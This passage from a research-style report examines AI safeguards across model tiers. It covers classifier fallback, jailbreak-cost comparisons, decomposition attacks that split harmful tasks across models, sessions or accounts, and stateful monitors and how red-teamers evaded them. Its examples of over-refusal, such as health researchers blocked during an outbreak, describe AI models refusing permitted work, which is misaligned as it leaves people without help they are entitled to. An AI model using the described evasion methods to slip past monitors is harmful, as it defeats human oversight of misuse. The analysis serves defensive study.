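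*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) makes a similar comparison for OpenAI's flagship, using requests related to biological misuse to test variants of one version of the model under different safeguards. An early variant without the biological classifiers rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only those would have missed the weakness in the model's trained refusals.

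This complicates comparisons between tiers, because two tiers may refuse equally often through the API even though one relies on its training and the other on a classifier. Published figures also don't always describe what a customer gets. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak tests on the model without the classifiers that protect it in production. According to the card, OpenAI can also make Astra refuse a wider range of requests from users it considers a potential risk, so strictness can vary between users of the same tier.

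Access varies too. OpenAI initially reserved Astra's most advanced security functions for a group of testers. The company warned that its safeguards may also flag legitimate activity as misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

Whether cheaper tiers have weaker safeguards depends on the kind of task. In the security tests by Saebo and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol refused far more requests for a proof of concept than Terra, the next cheaper model. When given DecompBench's tasks whole, however, the small closed models refused almost as often as the large ones. Provider filters and fallbacks caused nearly all the refusals in the security tests, but the strictest classifiers probably don't target fraud or tampering with audits, which many of DecompBench's tasks involve. Tiers may therefore differ most in the few fields for which developers build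 special classifiers.

A cheaper model can also be capable enough to need strict safeguards. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work. OpenAI rates both as "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). These ratings measure the models' capabilities, not how well their safeguards work, but they give OpenAI a reason to safeguard both.

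### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic says its cybersecurity classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as finding vulnerabilities, which attackers and defenders both do. They also block requests that are probably benign but have a small chance of being harmful. Anthropic calls this last group the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

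The margin reduces the number of harmful requests the classifier misses. It also limits the damage from weak jailbreaks, since an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only requests that were probably harmless.

Broader safeguards also cause more false alarms. At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions and acknowledged that some of those requests were harmless. It sent most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model because it preferred to release Fable 5 early with safeguards that were too broad. A few weeks later, it added a classifier that blocks a newly reported bypass in over 99 percent of cases but also flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging.

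Even a low interruption rate per session could matter for large teams. If each subagent independently had a 5 percent chance of being interrupted, a team of ten would have a 40 percent chance of at least one interruption. The chance would be lower if interruptions clustered. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 can coordinate hundreds of subagents, or even more than a thousand.

A safety margin lowers the threshold at which a safeguard acts, so the same split can affect each tier differently. In the invented password example, the manager's full request had a 7 percent chance of being harmful, and the executor's brief had a 30 percent chance.

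| Safeguard blocks above | Full request (7%) | Brief alone (30%) | Effect of splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Blocked | Blocked | None |
| 20% | Allowed | Blocked | The legitimate task fails |
| 40% | Allowed | Allowed | None |

A very strict tier blocks the manager whether or not the work is split, and a lenient tier never blocks it. Splitting changes the outcome only at the tier in between. Two researchers testing neighbouring tiers, one each, could therefore reach opposite conclusions, one that delegation is harmless and the other that it always causes a block.

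### Fallback changes the tier

When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user receives a notice. Anthropic considers this a far better experience than a refusal. For Fable 5.2, most of Anthropic's applications send flagged security requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Anthropic says API developers must configure fallback themselves. Two agent teams made of the same models can therefore produce different results when a request is flagged, because a team with fallback gets an answer from Opus while a team without it may be left with an unfinished step.

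Fallback can also turn a team running entirely on Fable 5.2 into a mixed team partway through a job. If a classifier flags an executor and Opus 4.8 answers in its place, the Fable 5.2 orchestrator still has to read the result. Anthropic's checks cover everything a model reads, so a classifier could flag the same material again when the executor reports back.

For harmful requests, falling back to a weaker model makes sense if that model can't supply what the safeguard is meant to withhold. Anthropic says the classifiers are mainly meant to prevent uniquely dangerous behaviour, not every use of a model in security work. After a report of a bypass led to Fable 5's temporary withdrawal in June 2026, the company checked whether other models could do the same work. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce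 the one exploit demonstrated in the report.

Fable 5's safeguards thus cover some work that cheaper models can do. Blocking that work changes which model does it but doesn't necessarily prevent it.

Organisations with a legitimate need can ask for fewer restrictions. Anthropic's product page for Fable 5.2 now lists Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 among the models that security teams can apply to use through the Cyber Verification Program, so the coverage gap mentioned earlier appears to have closed.

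### How much safeguards differ between developers

An orchestrator can also hand steps to models from other companies, and safeguards may differ more between companies than between two tiers from one company. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compared flagship models from four developers by estimating the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. The study defines this as a technique that works on more than 75 percent of harmful requests in at least one field. The fields were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks.

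| Model | Developer | Estimated cost to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; more than $14,000 |

For cyberattacks alone, the cost for Grok 4.5 was $24. The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound. If a universal jailbreak had been much cheaper to find, the researchers would probably have found one in their tests. The true cost could be far higher, or there might be no such jailbreak among the techniques they tried.

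FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), stresses that these figures measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, not what someone would pay for it. They also assume an attacker who makes little effort and uses FAR.AI's own tools. The tests left out attacks that adapt to a model's answers, so passing the tests doesn't show that a model is secure.

Timm and colleagues also found no universal jailbreak for two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. A request that falls back from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 therefore goes to a model that withstood the same set of attacks. A developer who replaced Fable 5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro would have changed the safeguards much more, even though both models were flagships.

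The study can't show how safeguards change from the top to the bottom of one company's range, because it includes no small models such as Haiku or Luna. FAR.AI also tested each model separately in chat, without tools or other agents. It finished these tests in July, but Gray Swan's November results still showed a difference between developers, with jailbreaks for chemical weapons succeeding more often against Gemini 4 Neon than against GPT-6.2 Astra.

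### Is a team only as guarded as its weakest member?

FAR.AI argues that an attacker who meets a refusal will try other models, so the security of the whole market depends heavily on the least secure frontier models an attacker can reach. If any of the four flagships would suffice for an attack, the relevant price is $58 or less, however well the others resist.

This holds only if the weakest model is good enough for the job. Suppose that model m refuses step s with probability r(m, s), and that an attacker sends each step to whichever capable model is least likely to refuse it. The attacker tries each step once. Then:

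chance that a safeguard stops the task ≥ the highest value, over all steps s, of [the lowest r(m, s) among models able to do s]

The safeguards still protect against the task if it has one necessary step that every capable model refuses.

In an invented example with a three-step task and two models, the strong model refuses 90 percent of steps that look harmful, and the weak model refuses nothing. If the weak model can do all three steps, no refusal stops the task and the strong model's safeguards don't matter. If the third step is too hard for the weak model and looks harmful, the strong model must do it, and the task fails at least 90 percent of the time. But if that hard step looks harmless, the strong model may refuse it only 2 percent of the time.

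In the last case, the attacker needs both the split and the second model. The split separates the difficult work from the parts that look harmful, and the weaker model does those parts. If the attacker used only the strong model, it would still refuse them 90 percent of the time.

In ordinary development teams, the orchestrator usually assigns steps by cost and skill, not permissiveness. If a refused step simply fails, the strictest executor can determine whether the whole job succeeds. Suppose a legitimate job has ten steps, and five go to an executor that wrongly refuses 10 percent of the steps it receives. Even if the other executors refuse none, the job has a 41 percent chance of at least one refusal. A mixed team that is too lenient towards someone who can choose among its models can therefore still be too strict towards other users.

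Protection can also depend on whether the best-guarded model is the orchestrator. When Fable 5.2 is the orchestrator, its classifiers check the user's full request before any work starts. They check only the brief if a cheaper model is the orchestrator and hands Fable 5.2 a single hard step. A strict orchestrator may not take full advantage of having the whole request, since GPT-4o refused fewer harmful browser tasks when it could delegate to specialists. It may also block legitimate work at the outset, which is one possible reading of Quesma's three failed tasks.

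### Safe models, unsafe combinations

The claim that attackers can misuse a combination of individually safe models comes from a 2024 paper by Jones and colleagues. In their setup, an attacker has a goal and a set of models. At each turn, the attacker looks at all earlier prompts and answers, chooses a model and a new prompt, and receives an answer. The attacker wins if an answer achieves the goal within a fixed number of turns. If the set contains only one model, this is the usual test of whether someone can misuse that model.

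The attacker must also have limited abilities. Someone who could produce the harmful result unaided would gain nothing from a second model, so their success would be weak evidence about the effect of combining models. Most of the attacks in the study were automated, meaning that a person chose a strategy in advance and couldn't improvise.

The experiments covered four domains: code with deliberate vulnerabilities, scripts for hacking, explicit images, and social media posts meant to turn particular users against a politician. In each, a strong model with strict refusals worked with a weaker model that refused less. Two controls used a single model, which either received the whole task or did every part of the divided task. The second control separates the effect of dividing the work from the effect of adding another model.

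| Task and models (weaker + stronger) | Weaker alone, whole | Stronger alone, whole | Weaker alone, split | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable code: Llama 2 70B + Claude 3 Opus | 2.0% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Vulnerable code: Mistral 7B + Claude 3 Opus | 24.3% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Hacking scripts: Mixtral 8x7B + Claude 3 Opus | 10.8% | 1.5% | 8.5% | 21.5% |
| Explicit images, everyday activities: Stable Diffusion + DALL-E 3 | 1.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 14.0% |
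| Explicit images, unrealistic settings: Stable Diffusion + DALL-E 3 | 2.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 30.0% |
| Explicit images, yoga: Stable Diffusion + DALL-E 3 | 0.0% | 1.0% | 12.0% | 54.0% |

These are success rates, so a failure can mean a refusal or a mistake. For the manipulative posts, Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus succeeded more often together than either did alone. The improvement was 5 percent when the posts targeted one user and 33 percent when they had to influence two at once.

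In the code and script tests, dividing the work hardly helped the weaker models in the table, and two of the three did worse. DecompBench, by contrast, found that dividing tasks for a single model sharply cut refusals and raised completion. The results probably differ because the models failed for different reasons. The Mistral and Mixtral models answered 99 percent of the script requests, so there were few refusals to prevent, and they mainly lacked skill. DecompBench's agents had the skill but refused the tasks when they were undivided.

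Most of Claude 3 Haiku's improvement on hacking scripts came from splitting the task. Its success rate rose from 3.8 to 10.8 percent when it did the divided task alone. With Claude 3 Opus as a partner, the rate reached 13.1 percent, but that further increase was within the margin of error. Opus did not improve when it did the divided task alone, probably because part of the task still looked harmful and it refused that part.

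The effect of the strong model's tier is less clear. Jones and colleagues conclude that the risk grows with the capability of both models. But for Llama 2 70B, the success rate on vulnerable code was 39.0 percent with Claude 3 Haiku, 39.3 percent with Sonnet and 42.7 percent with Opus, and these differences could be due to chance. The choice of weaker model had a much larger effect. When paired with Opus, success ranged from 4.0 percent for Llama 2 13B to 49.7 percent for Mistral 7B. Strengthening the safeguards on Opus alone would have prevented little of this misuse, because Haiku, the cheapest of the three Claude models, was almost as useful to Llama 2 70B.

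A more capable weak model doesn't always gain more from help, though. Working with Opus raised success on vulnerable code by 4 percentage points for Llama 2 13B, 41 points for the 70B version, and only 6 points for Mixtral 8x7B, which already succeeded on a quarter of the tasks by itself. The gain is small when a model is too weak to use the help or capable enough to need less of it. As open-weight models improve, some combinations will matter less because the weaker model can do the whole job.

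The results have limits beyond the age of the models. A language model wrote the coding and hacking tasks, and GPT-4 judged the results because expert reviewers would have been too expensive. The posts influenced only users that GPT-4 simulated from old messages by accounts in a disinformation campaign. The researchers also didn't try every way of jailbreaking the strong models, so a good jailbreak might have beaten the combination on some tasks. Combining models would still be a risk even if jailbreaks became impossible, because it doesn't depend on breaking a safeguard.

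Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) found in *Divide, Consult, Conquer* that current frontier models can still help a weaker model without safeguards complete some harmful tasks that the frontier models refuse when asked directly.

### A comparison that isolates the tier effect

To isolate the effect of tiers, a researcher needs to vary whether the task is whole or split, whether one tier or several do the work, and whether the task is harmful or legitimate. A whole task goes to one model, so the researcher must test each tier on it separately. This gives five conditions for harmful tasks, shown here with invented refusal rates, and the same five for matched legitimate tasks.

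| Condition | Refusal rate, harmful tasks |
|---|---|
| Strong model, whole task | 90% |
| Cheap model, whole task | 60% |
| Strong model, every step | 12% |
| Cheap model, every step | 6% |
| Both models, same steps | 8% |

Comparing only the strong model on the whole task with the mixed team would show a drop of 82 percentage points. The middle conditions show that 78 of those points come from splitting the task and 4 from giving some steps to the cheap model. The tiers differ by 30 points on whole tasks but only 6 on split ones, so a single number for "the tier effect" would be misleading.

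The legitimate tasks, which DecompBench lacks, test whether the models can still tell harmful work from legitimate work. If replacing the cheap executor with a stricter model raises the refusal rate equally for both, the team becomes less useful but no better at recognising harm.

All the split conditions should use the same steps, written in advance. Otherwise a strong orchestrator may write different briefs from a cheap one, and the comparison would again mix two changes. A researcher can then use the records for each step in the one-tier conditions to predict which tasks the mixed team should refuse. If the team refuses clearly more or fewer than predicted, the models are probably affecting one another, for example because an executor reads earlier results written by a different model. A follow-up experiment could let the orchestrator write its own briefs and swap the two models' roles.

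Fallback needs to be off, as in the controls for Quesma's test. An account's history can also distort the results. After an account sends hundreds of harmful whole tasks, the provider might consider it risky and make the model stricter before the split tasks begin. Using a separate account for each condition, with the provider's permission, would avoid this.

Even this design mixes differences in capability with differences in safeguards. Recording refusals, blocks and mistakes separately would help. A cleaner test would compare one model under two safeguard settings, such as Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 or the variants that SecureBio tested, but few outside researchers have the access this requires.

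The study would also need about 350 tasks per condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates of 12 and 6 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. Using the same tasks in every condition could reduce that number. Detecting the much larger effect of splitting would take only a few dozen tasks.

No published study appears to have run the full comparison. The closest ones each leave out something important:

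| Study | Whole task | Split, one tier | Split, several tiers | Harmful tasks | Legitimate tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| DecompBench | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Quesma | Some tasks | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Jones and colleagues come nearest to answering this question because they tested both models alone and together, but they mainly measured success, not refusal. DecompBench might be the easiest to extend. It already reports results for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, two tiers from one generation, on the same tasks, both whole and split. Researchers would need to add a team that combines the two models. They would also need to pair each of the 253 harmful tasks with a legitimate one.

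## Can safeguards judge the whole task instead of each step?

A safeguard that checks answers one at a time can approve every answer and still let a user assemble something it would have refused to provide all at once. In *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) formalized this problem mathematically and proved that a safeguard strict enough to limit what users can assemble this way must become less useful to some honest users.

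### Why permitted answers add up

Most safeguard tests check whether a model gave a forbidden answer. Glukhov and colleagues instead measure how much closer the answers bring someone to forbidden knowledge. The swindler in the invoice example could ask for a blank invoice in one conversation and a polite payment reminder in another. Neither answer would mention fraud, because the swindler combines them outside those conversations.

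Their measure compares an attacker's belief in the correct answer to a forbidden question before and after a series of exchanges with a model:

leakage = belief after × log(belief after ÷ belief before)

The logarithm measures how much the belief grew. Multiplying it by the final belief gives little weight to increases that leave the attacker ignorant. A rise from 10 to 90 percent and a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 percent are both ninefold, but with natural logarithms the first counts as 1.98 and the second as 0.02.

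The researchers tested this with multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, using models from 2024. They recorded a small model's confidence in the correct option before and after it queried a larger, filtered one. The small model gained more information from permitted questions than from a common automated jailbreak, and the permitted questions triggered the filters less often.

Suppose a safeguard guarantees that a single exchange leaks no more than ε on average, and that it judges each exchange without any record of the others. For k exchanges, the researchers proved that:

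expected total leakage ≤ kε + a term for the dependence between exchanges

The last term is zero if the answers are independent given what the attacker already believed. The bound on total leakage then grows in proportion to the number of exchanges, so to keep the total below a fixed limit over 100 exchanges, the safeguard must hold each one to a hundredth of that limit. The formula gives an upper bound, and the actual leakage may be much lower.

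A second theorem limits what an honest user can learn from one answer:

honest user's gain ≤ ε + what the forbidden knowledge leaves open about the user's question + what the answer teaches an attacker about permitted conclusions

The limit uses the forbidden question that makes the last two terms smallest. It has little effect on people whose questions are unrelated to forbidden knowledge. But a bank employee who wants to recognise counterfeit bills needs to know almost the same things as a counterfeiter, so a safeguard can't help the employee and withhold this knowledge from the counterfeiter unless it can tell them apart.

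Glukhov and colleagues compare the problem to the history of data privacy. Organisations used to remove names from datasets before publishing them, until researchers showed that combining the remaining details could still identify people. Differential privacy, a later method, adds random noise to limit what a release can reveal about any one person. Adding noise is less promising for AI models, because an error small enough to leave an average useful may stop a program from running.

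The bounds also cover only knowledge. DecompBench's agents changed files and databases, and such actions can cause harm even if the user learns nothing.

The bound for k exchanges assumes that the safeguard has no memory. A safeguard that kept a running total across exchanges could answer freely at first and become stricter only near the limit. It would need to identify which exchanges belong to the same task, and it would still have to choose between helping the bank employee and stopping the swindler.

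### Remembering one conversation

The simplest monitor with a memory rereads the whole conversation each time a new request arrives. It stores nothing beyond the conversation and decides before the work continues. The monitor in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* works this way and reached a defence rate of 93 percent.

Such monitors also do well in newer tests, as long as the work stays in one conversation. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, used GPT-4.1 mini to monitor agents attempting difficult security exercises, which the test's policy prohibited. The monitor caught nearly every attempt, with a modest rate of false alarms, when one conversation contained all the steps, but it caught about 20 percent when subagents did the steps in separate conversations.

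Ending the conversation between steps also affects the models that do the work. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) ran a comparison that DecompBench lacks, giving nine models the same steps in a single prompt, over several turns of one conversation, or in separate sessions. They used two harmful objectives and ran each combination of model, format and objective 20 times, for 1,080 runs in total. A run counted as successful if the combined results met at least half the criteria on a checklist.

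| How the steps arrived | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| One prompt | 18.7% |
| Several turns, one conversation | 26% |
| Separate sessions | 37.4% |

Success rose by about 7 percentage points when the steps arrived over several turns and by another 11 when the model no longer had the history. Because the steps were the same, rewording can't explain the increase. Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failures. This is the best evidence so far that clearing the history itself weakens safeguards, although the study measured success more directly than refusal.

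The effect isn't universal. Success hardly changed for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, and two objectives are too few to rank the models.

### Choosing what to remember about a user

A monitor that covers all of a user's conversations can't reread everything each time, so its designer has to decide what to keep. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, built a benchmark called BSD to test such monitors. A question qualified only if it met three conditions:

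- Strong models without safeguards agreed on the answer.
- Safety-trained Claude models refused to answer.
- Weak models usually answered incorrectly.

Only about 1 percent of the generated questions met the conditions, leaving 50 in biology and another set in cybersecurity. The conditions make it possible to measure uplift, which is what a weak model can do only with a strong model's help. When asked directly, GPT-5 answered only 1.3 percent of the biology questions correctly, mostly because it refused. A weak model that consulted GPT-5 in steps answered 50.6 percent correctly.

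To test detection, the researchers mixed the steps of these questions with steps from questions that frontier models don't refuse. The score in the table is the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful example above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | What it reads | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 8B | One request | 0.60 |
| Llama Guard 8B, trained on these attacks | One request | 0.76 |
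| Llama Guard 8B, trained on these attacks | The user's most suspicious requests | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | One request | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 70B | The user's most suspicious requests | 0.86 |

Jailbreaks were easier to detect. The two versions of Llama Guard scored 0.71 and 0.89 on them without any memory.

The stateful monitor scores each request for suspicion and stores up to 30 of each user's highest-scoring requests. When a new request arrives, a model reads the stored requests and decides whether the user is harmful. If so, the monitor blocks that user's later requests. Memory helped the larger model far more than the smaller one, which suggests that the monitor also needs a model capable enough to connect the stored requests.

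A simpler version stored only the most recent requests. It worked well when about half of a user's requests were harmful, but a user could push out the harmful requests by sending ordinary ones. Keeping the most suspicious requests instead reduces this problem, but false alarms still rose considerably when most of the traffic was harmless.

Choosing which requests to store by how suspicious they look has another weakness. The monitor scores each request by itself, so it may discard a harmless-looking step that turns out to be essential. Guard models rated about 97 percent of DecompBench's steps safe, so a memory filled according to their scores could easily omit most of the task.

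Isak and Dressman therefore keep a record of what each user has obtained. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. After each session, a language model reads only the answers and identifies which components they contain. Their monitor, Magnet, permanently adds these components to the user's record and flags the user when the record contains enough components of any one attack. Harmless sessions and repeated answers add nothing to the record.

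The researchers compared three detectors on 336 scenarios. Precision is the share of flagged cases that were attacks, and recall is the share of attacks that the detector flagged.

| Detector | What it keeps between sessions | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per session | Nothing | 96.2% | 44.6% |
| Compressed history | The 20 most suspicious messages | 94.5% | 72.0% |
| Magnet | Components obtained | About 95% | 75.0% |

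Most of the improvement came from having any memory. Magnet's advantage over the compressed history was about five attacks if half of the scenarios were attacks, so it could be due to chance. The difference was larger when the researchers filled the history with 25 copies of one session. Magnet then had 66 percent recall, and the compressed history had 43 percent.

Magnet can detect only attacks that experts have already listed. It also tracks one user ID, so it would miss an attacker who spread the components over several accounts.

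### Following work across accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues describe a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers used Claude Code against thirty targets. The attackers' orchestrator ran outside Anthropic's service and gave Claude small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic later identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions, and banned the accounts.

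The researchers built a monitor that attempts this while the work is still going on. For each new request, it follows these steps:

1. A standard monitor gives the request a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. Another program converts the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and places it in a group with similar conversations from any account.
3. The group stores its most suspicious conversations and removes duplicates.
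4. If the request looks suspicious enough, or the group has collected several moderately suspicious conversations, a language model reads the evidence together and allows or refuses the request.

The attacks used to test the monitor came from a team with two model tiers. The orchestrator, a weaker open-weight model called gpt-oss-120b, directed GPT-5.2 subagents that carried out the steps. The orchestrator solved none of the difficult security exercises alone, but the team solved 36.7 to 40.0 percent. The monitor saw only the GPT-5.2 conversations, as a provider would if the attacker ran the orchestrator privately.

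With ten benign conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 81 to 87 percent of the attacks and refused something in 2.4 to 3.1 percent of benign conversations. A standard monitor caught 75 percent with a similar rate of false alarms. With a hundred benign conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 66 percent and the standard monitor caught 55 percent, both with false alarms in 1.5 percent of benign conversations.

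An attack counted as caught once the monitor refused a single harmful request, so the attacker might already have finished much of the work by then. The stateful monitor intervened about 30 percent earlier than the standard one. However, both monitors caught fewer attacks as benign traffic increased, and a large provider may have far more than a hundred benign conversations for each harmful one.

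Six testers then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, using 1,159 user IDs. They could see its suspicion scores and how it grouped their conversations. They found that an attack could be scattered across neighbouring groups, which delayed the review, so the researchers changed the monitor to consider several related groups at once. The monitor flagged all 29 sessions in which the testers divided an attack within one conversation. It also caught more of the ordinary jailbreaks as evidence from other sessions accumulated, because the testers reused variants across accounts.

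The researchers conclude that the monitor helps but doesn't solve the problem, since a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

Isak and Dressman kept each attack within one model family, and they expect attacks to succeed more often if each step goes to the model least likely to recognise its harm. If the models belonged to different companies, detecting such an attack would require the companies to combine records about their users. Even within one company, each user's record has to cover all model tiers. If each tier kept its own record, an attack split between tiers would leave only part of the evidence in each.

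### Cost and privacy

Storing the evidence takes little space. If Magnet's list contained 200 components, each user's record would take 25 bytes, and the records of a billion users would fit on a phone. Most of the cost comes from running a language model to read the answers from every session.

The cross-account monitor saves work by comparing each new conversation with a summary of each group instead of with every earlier conversation. It sends so few requests to the second language model that about 99 percent of traffic has almost no added delay.

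A probe that reads activations, like Anthropic's, can further reduce the computation needed for the first check. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes one that detected 93.1 percent of harmful sections of agent work, compared with 72.7 percent for a language model that read the text. Both were calibrated to flag at most 5 percent of benign agent records. With 64 simultaneous users and one additional graphics processor, the probe slowed the model's output by 0.6 percent. Catching work divided between sessions would still require a way to combine the probe's results, but a cross-account monitor could use them as its suspicion scores.

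Privacy is harder to protect than computing time. The three designs retain different amounts of information about users:

- BSD's monitor keeps up to 30 of a user's requests, selected because they look suspicious.
- Magnet keeps a list of components, which reveals less than the messages themselves, but a model must read every answer to produce it.
- The cross-account monitor keeps suspicious conversations and uses them to judge other people's requests.

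Under the third design, a user can be refused partly because of what strangers do. For example, fifty students working on the same security exercise would produce many similar conversations from different accounts, much as one attacker with fifty accounts would. The monitor would have to tell the two cases apart, and if it refused the students, they would have no way of knowing why.

### False alarms on long projects

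Magnet's permanent record could be a problem for people who use a model for years. Suppose a web developer's ordinary work can include three components that are also on the list for one kind of attack, and each session has an independent 2 percent chance of producing each component. The developer would have about a 0.6 percent chance of obtaining all three within 10 sessions, and about a 65 percent chance within 100.

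If the marks expired after a month, the developer would accumulate fewer of them, but so would an attacker who worked slowly. Raising the number of components needed for a flag would also reduce false alarms but let more attacks through.

False alarms also outnumber correct flags when attacks are rare. If half of the 336 scenarios were attacks, Magnet's results imply that it flagged about 3.6 percent of the benign ones. If the same rates applied to a service where 1 user in 1,000 was an attacker, only about 2 percent of flagged users would be attackers. A provider could reasonably use such a flag to start a closer review, but banning every flagged user would mostly punish honest users.

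The published rates may also be too optimistic for legitimate security work. The benign traffic in the cross-account tests came mostly from ordinary programming and web tasks. A penetration tester's authorised project would look much more like the attacks and, over several weeks, could produce many of the same intermediate results.

BSD's benign and harmful requests cover similar subjects, so they are harder to tell apart. This may explain why harmless requests hurt detection there, while Isak and Dressman found that adding benign sessions made little difference. Their benign examples included ordinary ChatGPT conversations, which are easier to distinguish from an attack.

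### Sending the purpose with the brief

An orchestrator could also prevent some errors before a monitor is needed by including the step's purpose in the executor's brief. In the invented password example, details such as the director's approval lowered the estimated chance of harm from 30 to 7 percent, below the 20 percent threshold. A fuller brief could also help a safeguard recognise a harmful task, if the brief is honest.

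The benefit depends on how often attackers make the same claim. If 60 percent of honest briefs and 10 percent of intruders' briefs mention approval, the difference is sixfold, as assumed earlier.

| Share of intruders who claim approval | Estimated chance of harm when a brief claims approval |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7% |
| 35% | 20% |
| 60% | 30% |

Once more than 35 percent of intruders claim approval, the estimate rises above the threshold and the safeguard stops the honest manager again. At 60 percent, the claim is uninformative to the executor. Below that rate, omitting it makes a brief more suspicious. In the first row, a brief that doesn't mention approval has a 49 percent chance of being harmful, so an honest user whose orchestrator omits the purpose is worse off than before.

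A stated purpose doesn't always affect real models the way this calculation assumes. Mentions of authorisation made some models stricter in the tests by Campbell and colleagues and by Saebo and colleagues, so adding a purpose to a brief could cause a refusal.

Isak and Dressman argue that a safeguard should record stated intent separately from what the user has obtained, because an attacker can easily reword the intent. A convincing statement of intent would then affect the first record without erasing the second. This seems a better way to use stated intent than letting it override a refusal.

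A provider that runs both the orchestrator and the executor could avoid relying on the orchestrator's summary by attaching the user's original request to every brief, or by sending it only to the executor's classifier. This would restore details lost through careless delegation, such as the director's approval. The original request could still contain a lie, and an attacker who divides the task privately would never send the provider the full request.

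In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested how well safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok withstand a persistent and deceptive user. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that all four produced plans for attacks that GAO judged feasible after doing its own research and interviewing experts. Each plan took less than 12 hours. The information wasn't new, but the platforms assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months.

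The prompts triggered safeguards in every test. The platforms refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but GAO got past these measures with common techniques. Its summary doesn't separate the results by technique, so the tests don't show how often a false purpose works. Four successes also don't establish a success rate for other users.

They show that detecting a problem once may not be enough. A safeguard that judges each request separately ignores the evidence from its earlier refusals, whereas a stateful monitor could use those refusals to apply stricter checks to later requests. It would have to do so carefully, because honest users also rephrase requests after a refusal.

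### Verified identity and trusted access

A provider can check some claims instead of accepting them from the text. The options differ in what they establish:

| Information | What the provider learns | What it helps with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | What the user or orchestrator claims | Refusals caused by a vague brief | Anyone can write it |
| Verified identity | Who holds the account | Linking sessions and limiting new accounts | A real name doesn't make the work legitimate |
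| Trusted access | That the provider approved a user for certain work | Refusals of legitimate specialist work | An approved user or a thief can misuse the access |

Verifying users' identities mainly helps monitors. Both BSD's monitor and Magnet assume one attacker has one account. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could change accounts, but point out that this takes time, may require new payment details and can look unusual. They suggest that providers could eventually use identity checks like those banks must carry out. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts through payment methods, devices or internet addresses, which are harder to replace than a username.

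Such links can be wrong. Colleagues may share an internet address or a company payment card, so a monitor that merges their records could treat unrelated projects as one suspicious task. Identity checks would also exclude people who have good reasons to remain anonymous or who lack the necessary documents.

Trusted access addresses over-refusal more directly. The Next Web reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. A provider that had already verified the agency and approved it for biological research could have applied less restrictive safeguards, so the researchers wouldn't have needed to explain the outbreak in every request.

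Suppose that the approval in the password example came from the provider's own records and only 1 percent of intruders could obtain it. The estimated chance of harm would fall to 0.7 percent, and it would stay there even if every intruder learned to claim approval in writing. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Trusted Access rely on this advantage, but they approve a field of work, so their approval doesn't show that the director authorised this particular password check.

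GovAI classes monitoring and access control together as measures that developers apply when they deploy a model. A monitor needs stable identities to connect a user's steps reliably, and access control needs monitoring because an attacker who steals an approved account would otherwise have the same freedom as its owner. A provider could relax the safeguards on single requests for approved users but continue to monitor their work as a whole. The monitor would need a record of the kind of work each user was approved for, or it would flag the projects that the programme was meant to allow.

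## What does this mean for testing and releasing frontier models?

Attackers already divide harmful work between sessions and agents, so a safeguard test that uses only whole-task prompts doesn't cover this method. But the known cases are weak evidence of how often the method works. The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 also showed how hard it is to agree on how severe a safeguard failure is, even when only one model is involved.

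### Split work in real attacks

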